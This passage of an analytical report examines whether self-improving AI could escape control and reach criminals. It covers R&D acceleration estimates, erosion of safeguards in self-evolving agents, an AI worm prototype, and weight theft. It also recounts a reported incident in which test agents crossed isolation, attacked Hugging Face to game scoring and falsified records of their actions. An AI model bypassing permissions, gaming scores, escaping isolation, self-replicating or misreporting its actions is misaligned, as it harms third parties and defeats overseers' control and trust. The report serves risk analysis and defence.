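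METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, much of which was also open to more than one interpretation.

Progress can speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the index, found that the growth of the best scores had already almost doubled in April 2024. At the time, developers were succeeding with a new idea of their own, which was to build reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, and to use more training by trial and error. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports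 that METR is nonetheless confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause that acceleration.

Anthropic's assessment changed over the same months. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version of that report gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

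On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the acceleration has happened or is expected. Anthropic based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore a forecast from the people with the best access to the evidence, and should not count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

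The evidence from Anthropic supports the existence of a feedback loop, but it is much weaker for anything beyond that. Globaia, a website that summarises METR's findings, notes that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". METR's figure also did not show that progress would keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips.

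### Whether the gains are only automated coding

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still argue that AI has only automated the writing of code. On this view, progress depends on choosing the right problems and understanding the results, and faster coding helps little with either. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, with everything else unchanged, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double its speed.

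Kwa, a researcher at METR, reverses this reasoning. Suppose again that coding took half the working time, and that every project needs a fixed mixture of coding and other work. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code, but Anthropic reported eight times as much code. Kwa infers that extra code can partly replace other work, for instance when researchers try an idea they would once have debated. Kwa also infers that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers achieve. Other people at METR disagree. One reply to Kwa describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often, which would mean that much of the additional code achieves little.

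Evidence that AI has research judgement of its own would be a better answer to the sceptic. Anthropic looked for this in 129 real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But these were all moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

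Judging whole projects seems harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The benchmark has 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree about 77% of the time.

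*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful test of how well a model decides which experiments to run. To separate this judgement from coding skill, it splits the work between two agents. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results but cannot run code. A second agent, the same one in every trial, carries out the experiments. Each attempt has up to 40 hours of use of one H100, a powerful AI chip. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

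The main result is a ratio of chip times, so a model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3, with a margin of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025 the best models' scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has automated only coding.

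But some of the test's results support the sceptic. The quality of the final solutions, regardless of how much compute the models used, shows no such acceleration and has doubled about every 15 months throughout. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the best human attempts, the experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring function in four of the tasks, so that the model had to judge its own progress. Efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks that could be chance.

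They also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality. Most of the better ones combined known methods, some altered a known method, and none contained a new component. The human experts' solutions didn't either, with about 72% being combinations and 8% alterations. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little to produce a new idea, so although the result shows that current gains do not come from invention, it does not show that the models are less inventive than the experts.

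Anthropic believes most progress in the field doesn't need inventions. Major new ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, AI could speed up the field a good deal before it has any original ideas, though progress might slow later, when the routine improvements run out.

### A model of the feedback

Better software does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades away depends on which effect is stronger. A simple model compares them using the returns parameter, r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

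Call the efficiency of the software S and the total research effort so far E. By the definition of r, S is proportional to Eʳ. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so the effort added each month is proportional to S. From there the result follows in three steps:

1. The growth rate of E is the effort added each month divided by the total so far, so it is proportional to S/E.
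2. E is proportional to S^(1/r), which makes S/E proportional to S^((r−1)/r).
3. S grows r times as fast as E, so its growth rate is also proportional to S^((r−1)/r).

Each time S doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^((r−1)/r). Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

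| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | About 510 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | About 38 months |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0 | About 20 months |

With r at 2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20.5 months. That is an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, and no real software could achieve it. In one of their examples, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. The model is useful for predicting the direction and early pace of change, but not where it ends.

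Davidson and Eth (2025), writing for the research group Forethought, compared the past rate of software progress in several fields with the growth in research effort behind it. They concluded that progress has probably outpaced effort, which would put r above 1. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The first three doublings take 6, 17 and 48 months if r is 0.4, and 6, 3.6 and 2.2 months if it is 3.6.

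Newer data have not narrowed the range much. On a steady growth path, the return to research, r, equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so the figures here assume, for illustration, that research effort triples every year. One estimate for the early stage of training is that efficiency also triples each year, which makes r 1. An estimate of 2.5-fold for the largest models gives 0.8, and a recent estimate of tenfold for the whole development process gives 2.1. These values fall on both sides of 1, the point where progress switches from fading away to speeding up.

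The simple model also assumes that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues break that assumption into two links: how much more capable the models become when software improves, and how much more research a more capable model makes possible. The acceleration sustains itself only if the return to research multiplied by the strength of both links exceeds 1. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate based on engineers' reports of the help they get is 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The loop was therefore at about 60% of the required strength, although it appeared to be getting stronger.

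That estimate leaves out the models' growing skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added it, assuming that TasteVal's trend applies to research at the leading companies and that AI directs all of that research. The loop then becomes self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If human researchers still take a third of research spending, the loop is self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments use more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, but they show how much the result depends on the last part of the work that people do. METR (2026) had raised a related concern in the spring, criticising Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

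### Experiments need compute

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that software can multiply the number of automated researchers but cannot make the chips they need for experiments. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, so a thousand researchers sharing one cluster may spend most of their time waiting. This objection applies even to the best-funded companies, and more strongly to a criminal group.

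The companies' spending fits the objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments. Model size also seems to matter. They cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that software efficiency improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. If some improvements show up only in large models, researchers who can afford only small experiments will miss them.

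How strict the limit is depends on whether more or better thinking can replace experiments. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra researchers don't help once all the chips are in use, but if thinking can largely replace experiments, a shortage of chips only slows research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using data on how AI companies divided their spending between labour and compute as prices changed. One version of their analysis suggested that labour and compute replace each other easily, while another, which accounted for the growing size of leading experiments, suggested that they hardly do.

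TasteVal is evidence that thinking can replace at least some computing. A model that scores 2 gets to the same result in half the chip time. Models also became better at predicting how an experiment would turn out, and an accurate prediction makes running it unnecessary. By late 2026, the best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by about October 2030. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it used chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the margin of error included the possibility of no gain.

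All of this work ran on single chips and could be scored quickly and reliably. An experiment at the scale of a leading model may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale. Lorica reports that METR, which had a closer view of such work at Anthropic, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. This does not rule out a limit that appears later, and METR could not publish much of what it saw.

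Factors other than compute can also limit self-improvement. In computing, Amdahl's law states that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts dominate. For example, AlphaEvolve made one routine 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code, and staff had more ideas than they could pursue. In the future the company considers most likely, AI does most of the development while people continue to set the direction and judge the results.

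Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms and at other work that can be tested quickly and with few resources, while its usefulness in the wider economy grows at an ordinary pace. A narrow acceleration would be less of a threat than the one Good imagined, but it could still be dangerous, because attempts to break into a computer can be tested the same way.

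## How a self-changing system can slip out of its makers' control

A system can improve itself quickly and still stay under its makers' control. Google, for example, could have stopped AlphaZero's training at any moment. Premise 2 is that a system can escape its makers' oversight. In the loose version of the fear, this happens without anyone stealing the system.

People use the word "uncontrolled" for three different conditions:

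- A system is opaque when its makers no longer understand it well enough to explain or predict what it does.
- A system is out of bounds when it does things that nobody gave it permission to do. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) uses the term "overreach" for cases where an agent knowingly goes beyond the limits its user intended.
- A system is out of reach when copies of it run on machines where nobody responsible for it can stop them.

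Each condition can occur without the others. All large models are somewhat opaque, but a company can still switch off its own. A simple worm can be out of reach even though experts understand every line of its code. Only a system that is out of reach fully satisfies premise 2. The other two conditions make a system more likely to end up out of reach, because people are slow to notice trouble in a system they can't predict, and an agent that ignores its permissions may get onto machines its makers don't control.

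### Degrees of lost control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classify loss of control by its consequences. They consider severity, which covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
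- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

An opaque system may do no harm. A system that exceeds its permitted limits usually causes a deviation, though a single forbidden action in a power grid could do far more damage. Copies out of reach are harder to contain, which pushes an event towards bounded loss of control. They would cause strict loss of control only if they could also do irreversible harm on an enormous scale.

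The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government standard for national-level events. A program doesn't need intelligence to do that much harm. The NotPetya worm of 2017 followed a fixed script and caused more than $10 billion of damage (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*).

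Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate their cost. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, and four scenarios ended in extinction. Because the method uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, it can't represent a program that does little damage but that nobody can remove.

Official definitions differ on where loss of control begins. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably includes the case of a coding system that wiped a production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes that case because the users regained control easily.

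### How safeguards wear away

Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it refuses harmful requests and respects its permissions. If the system then changes itself, the test results describe an earlier version. Gong and colleagues use three ideas from evolution to explain what can go wrong. Variation produces different ways of doing a task, selection keeps the ones that score well, and inheritance carries them into later versions.

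A coding agent might have to repair a program but lack permission to change one of the files. On some attempts it asks the owner for access, and on others it bypasses the restriction. If the evaluator checks only whether the program works, the bypass gets a high score. The agent saves the bypass as a skill, without recording that it breaks a rule, and uses it in later repairs. If someone trains a new model on records of that work, the model may learn the same habit. Deleting the saved skill would then not remove the habit from the new model.

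A small advantage is enough for such shortcuts to become the majority. Suppose 1% of an agent's skills bypass a permission, and each round of updating copies these twice as often as the others. The ratio of unsafe to safe skills doubles every round, from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds, when more than half the skills are unsafe. This can happen without an attacker and without the system aiming to escape.

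The obvious remedy is an evaluator that also checks for safety, but it can only judge the information it receives. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Two updates get it there with the same score and number of steps, but one displaces the sushi. If the evaluator receives identical information about both updates, any decision rule it applies will give them the same result, so a stricter pass mark would accept both or reject both.

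One solution is to find a second update that the evaluator can't tell apart from the proposed one but that behaves differently. The system runs both from the same starting point, and a model judges whether the proposed one is less safe. Over ten rounds of self-updating in small simulated worlds, this method cut the share of runs in which safety got worse at some point from 30.39% to 0.43%. The gain was smaller in simulated customer-service conversations, which are messier. There, the method gave a harmful update a higher risk score than a harmless one about 83% of the time, compared with 68% when the model judged each update alone.

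### Safety before and after self-improvement

Several groups have measured this erosion. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that keeps notes on strategies that have worked. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of work on ordinary software problems. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and by then it neither refused nor succeeded in the other 25% of cases. The model's weights stayed the same, so the notes alone caused these changes.

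Changing the weights can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues also tested models trained with the Absolute Zero method, in which a model sets its own problems, and found that they had become less safe. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three families of models fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-evolution. Much of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

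Practice at harmless work can make an agent more likely to do harm. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that had gathered experience only from harmless tasks. All seven became less safe on all three tests. For example, GPT-4o carried out 50% of harmful requests in a web browser, up from 37%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 23%, up from 17%.

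To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, compared with 51% with the experience, so the content of the memories was responsible. A record of completed tasks contains many examples of how to proceed and few of when to stop. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

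Those tests measured how agents respond to harmful requests. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also cause harm without being asked to. They gave agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, let them save skills, and then gave them harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 then caused harm in the new session. On average, 13.1% of the final tasks led to harm. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the figure was 1.5%.

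Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary experience makes agents more likely to follow a harmful order, but seldom makes them cause harm without being told to. Bad experience can make them cause harm unprompted, and its effects can continue after the task where the agent acquired it.

Mao and colleagues also tried checking skills both when an agent saves them and when it retrieves them. In tests on one agent, this reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also lowered task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A milder version reduced harm to 5.3% and kept completion at 52.0%. Safeguards can therefore survive self-improvement reasonably well if someone designs the process to preserve them. These experiments are evidence that self-changing agents break their limits more readily, but they don't show that the agents escape their makers' control.

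### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had removed some of their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to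 have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

The agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though on a small scale. Their behaviour was hard to check because the records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. Some of the communication was also missing from the data.

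However, the agents did not permanently escape their makers' control. Their activity wound down on 12 July after many of their runs ended. The incident looks like a deviation on the Apollo Research scale.

Some people see the attack as a warning that agents are already slipping out of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Moody, 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*). She based this judgement on the scale of the agents' cooperation, the ambition of their plans and their use of deception. Hinton argues more generally that an AI system given a harmless goal may work out intermediate goals of its own, and that some of these may be harmful even though no person intended it (reported in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

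Others blame careless engineering. Newport points out in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that the test was meant to see whether the systems could break into computers, so the fact that they did revealed no surprising new ability. "The real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness," Newport concludes. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, stressed that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, Governance Intelligence reported. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was warned after earlier tests that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. The National (2026) reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared the company to a chemical firm whose product ate through its container and spilt into the community.

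The criticism of OpenAI is well founded, but weak barriers explain only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why hundreds of them cooperated to attack it. Cools also said that the system had followed specific instructions, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the agents recognised the attack as outside their tasks. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* attributes the attack to both the agents' misalignment and a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure".

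Later events also make it hard to dismiss the attack as one company's isolated mistake. Moody describes a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent created false identities and tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Ma reports that in September OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

A system can leave its makers' oversight because of their mistakes, so carelessness would not count against premise 2 even if it were the whole explanation. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the agents each time they gained new capabilities. This mistake matters especially for systems that change.

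### When copies spread

A system is hardest to stop once it can copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that leading AI agents have already attempted this in controlled tests. Whether copying leads to an outbreak depends on the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists also use for diseases. Here, R is the average number of new copies that each running copy makes before somebody removes it.

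If R is 1.5, one copy becomes an average of 1.5 in the next round, 2.25 in the one after that, and about 58 in the tenth (1.5¹⁰). If R is 0.8, even 100 copies lead to only about 11 in the tenth round, and the spread dies out. The threshold between growth and decline is 1. These are averages, so luck matters while there are few copies. If the number of new copies each one makes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one copy still has about a 42% chance of dying out.

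R depends on the defenders as well as the program. Suppose each copy makes a new one every two days and lasts three days before somebody removes it, so that R is 1.5. If defenders remove copies after 1.6 days instead, R falls to 0.8. They could also lower R from 1.5 to 1 by protecting a third of the machines that the program would otherwise infect. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak without catching every copy at once or securing every computer.

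The Morris worm of 1988 shows that a program can escape its maker's control without learning anything. According to the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security but badly underestimated how often the worm would copy itself onto machines that already had it. The extra copies overwhelmed those machines. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Administrators ended the outbreak within days by cleaning and repairing their machines.

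Repairs work well against a worm with a fixed method of attack because they block every copy. In June 2026 Guan and colleagues announced a prototype worm that instead uses an AI model to devise a different attack for each machine. The model is open-weight and small enough to run on a single graphics chip, so the worm can run it on computers it has taken over, where no AI company could switch it off.

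The researchers planted common security weaknesses in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines and ran the prototype there 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, it gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged about five generations, and some reached seven. For comparison, one copy with an R of 1.5 would produce about 20 new copies over five generations. But nobody removed copies during the experiment, so it didn't measure R against defenders.

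The test favoured the worm in other ways. Guan and colleagues say on their website that the network was a worst case because it had no internal barriers, and that even basic ones would substantially limit the spread. The worm took about five days to reach half the machines, which is slow for a worm and would give defenders time to respond. But the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and it used only known types of weakness. They have not released the program, and the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* says that building such a worm still takes technical expertise.

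Critics doubt that the result would carry over to real networks. Dan Lahav, head of the security company Irregular, says in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and may set off alarms. The consultancy Forrester's commentary *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* notes that only slightly more than half of the worm's attempts to exploit weaknesses succeeded, and that modern security tools could detect the failed ones.

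Nicolas Papernot, who led the research, told the newspaper that defending against such a worm would take "a perfectly secure system", which is not currently feasible. Keeping the worm out of every machine would require such a system, but an outbreak ends if each infected machine continues to infect fewer than one other on average. David Lie, a computer scientist at Toronto who did not work on the prototype, says in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) that the same AI technology can also find and fix the weaknesses that a worm would exploit.

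The prototype adapts to its targets and collects useful information as it spreads, but Guan and colleagues describe no process that improves the underlying model. A worm that also learned to copy itself faster or avoid removal for longer would raise its R. Defences that kept R at 0.8 one month might fail to keep it below 1 the next.

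## How such a system could reach criminals

A worm can spread by itself without criminals ever obtaining it. Criminals who want their own self-improving system have to get its parts, some of which are far easier to copy than others.

| Part | How easily it copies | Whether anyone can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | A person can carry it in memory | No |
| The code of the improvement loop | In seconds, as small files | No, once it is public |
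| The weights | Perfectly, but the files are very large | No, once a copy is out of reach |
| The training data | Easily where it is public, though it is bulky | Hardly ever |
| The compute | Not at all; somebody has to buy, rent or hijack it | Yes, a provider can cut it off |
| The people who can run it | Not at all; a group has to recruit or train them | Partly, since they can quit or go to prison |

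The ideas behind such a system are the hardest part to keep secret. RAND (2024), an American research institute, points out in a study on protecting AI models that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture, the design fixed before training begins, and leave with it. Many of a company's staff also need to know the architecture. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies.

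Much of the training data was never secret, because developers scrape it from public websites or buy it from data brokers. Yang and colleagues also list ready-made public collections, the largest of which contain more than a hundred trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Whether there is anything to steal

None of these parts is a secret formula that makes a program improve itself, so a sceptic can argue that premise 3 rests on a mistake. On this view, a leading company's advantage is a combination of thousands of small improvements, a great many chips and an organisation that knows how to use them, and a thief cannot steal that combination.

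The best reply is that anyone who steals a finished model gets the results of much of that work. RAND treats the weights as the main target because they combine the results of the compute, the data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than a dollar for about 150,000 words. A thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which is harder to protect than the weights, and enough compute to run the model.

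But thieves would get only the abilities the model had when they stole it. To make a better one, they would need most of the other parts in the table, including skilled people unless the model could do those people's work. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models could not yet do that work unaided. The objection is therefore still good against the strong form of the fear, though it gets weaker as models get better at research. It does little to answer the smaller worry that criminals could steal a powerful tool.

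### Methods and code in public

Anyone can already read how to build an improvement loop. In a 2026 survey with a public online repository, Yang and colleagues sort the published methods by the stage at which the model takes over from people: collecting training data, selecting the best of it, training on it, and refining answers when somebody uses the model. A fifth component, automatic evaluation, guides the other four. DiscoRL's code and finished learning rule have been public since 2025.

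Some code leaks by accident. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. Claude Code is software around a model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved this kind of software. Such code could be useful to someone who already has a capable model.

Premise 3 is therefore true of the idea and the code. Criminals can get both for free, and deleting the original files would not remove the copies other people have made. But the idea and the code are of little use to them without a model and the compute to train it.

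### Open weights and how far they trail

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the most expensive part of a self-improving system. Other people can then add an improvement loop. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, for example, was built this way in 2025 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. This didn't require Alibaba's help, and Alibaba could not have taken its model back. A criminal group with the same skills and chips could have done the same.

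Many open-weight models are available. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of China's known leading models are fully open-weight. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the best closed models by some months.

The gap is hard to state more exactly because it depends on which ability one compares. In June 2026 more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models for security work, including open-source ones, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They were asking the government to lift restrictions on Mythos, so they had a reason to play down what set it apart. The security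 commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, equally capable, but offers this as an opinion, without a measurement.

The lag between closed and open models limits how long security can keep a closed model's abilities from criminals. If open models are six months behind, even perfect security would work for only about six months, unless the open developers decided not to publish the model that caught up.

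A six-month lag can also mean a larger gap in ability than it used to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. A model six months behind would trail by a factor of about 2.8 at the newer pace, up from about 1.7 at the older one.

### Stolen and leaked weights

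In the best-known leak of model weights, somebody posted Meta's language model LLaMA on the open internet in early March 2023. Meta had been sharing it only with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of a model whose performance approached GPT-4's. RAND was referring to these incidents when it wrote that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Neither model would be worth stealing today, since much better ones are free, but the leaks are still useful examples because nobody managed to recall the models.

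To help companies judge their defences, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It identified 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model's weights, then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
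| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and install.

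Large files are easier to guard than small ones. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit would give less protection to the model's architecture, which might be small enough to email.

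The word "probably" in the table matters too, because a thief who makes many attempts needs only one to succeed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a company that catches one can close the gap it used, but the calculation shows why RAND wants several layers of defense.

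### The levels that laboratories reach

SL3 is the security level most relevant to the fear of criminals. Companies do not publish audits against RAND's scale, so the available figures are estimates. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart put most leading laboratories between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed them broadly at SL3 in 2026, but called the recent lapses at Anthropic evidence of a low baseline.

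According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways into a system, and Anthropic believes that no other leading developer could stop them either. Its aim is therefore slightly narrower than SL3, which includes insiders. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some thought a company could not secure its weights unless it limited access to the low tens of people.

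Security too weak to stop governments from stealing a model's weights could also help criminals, because those governments might fail to keep the weights secure. In 2017 hackers published attack tools they had taken from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

Such a system could also arrive before the security needed to protect it is ready. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields including AI as soon as early 2027. RAND's five years would run until 2029. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that networks cut off from the outside world were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in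 the near future". It aims to complete a broader set of security improvements by July 2027. The company expects to remain well protected against most attempts at theft, but says it can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

### Copying a model by questioning it

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it to someone else's model against the owner's terms is a kind of theft.

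Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that such attempts had increased over the previous year. In one campaign, Google identified more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get its Gemini model to reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

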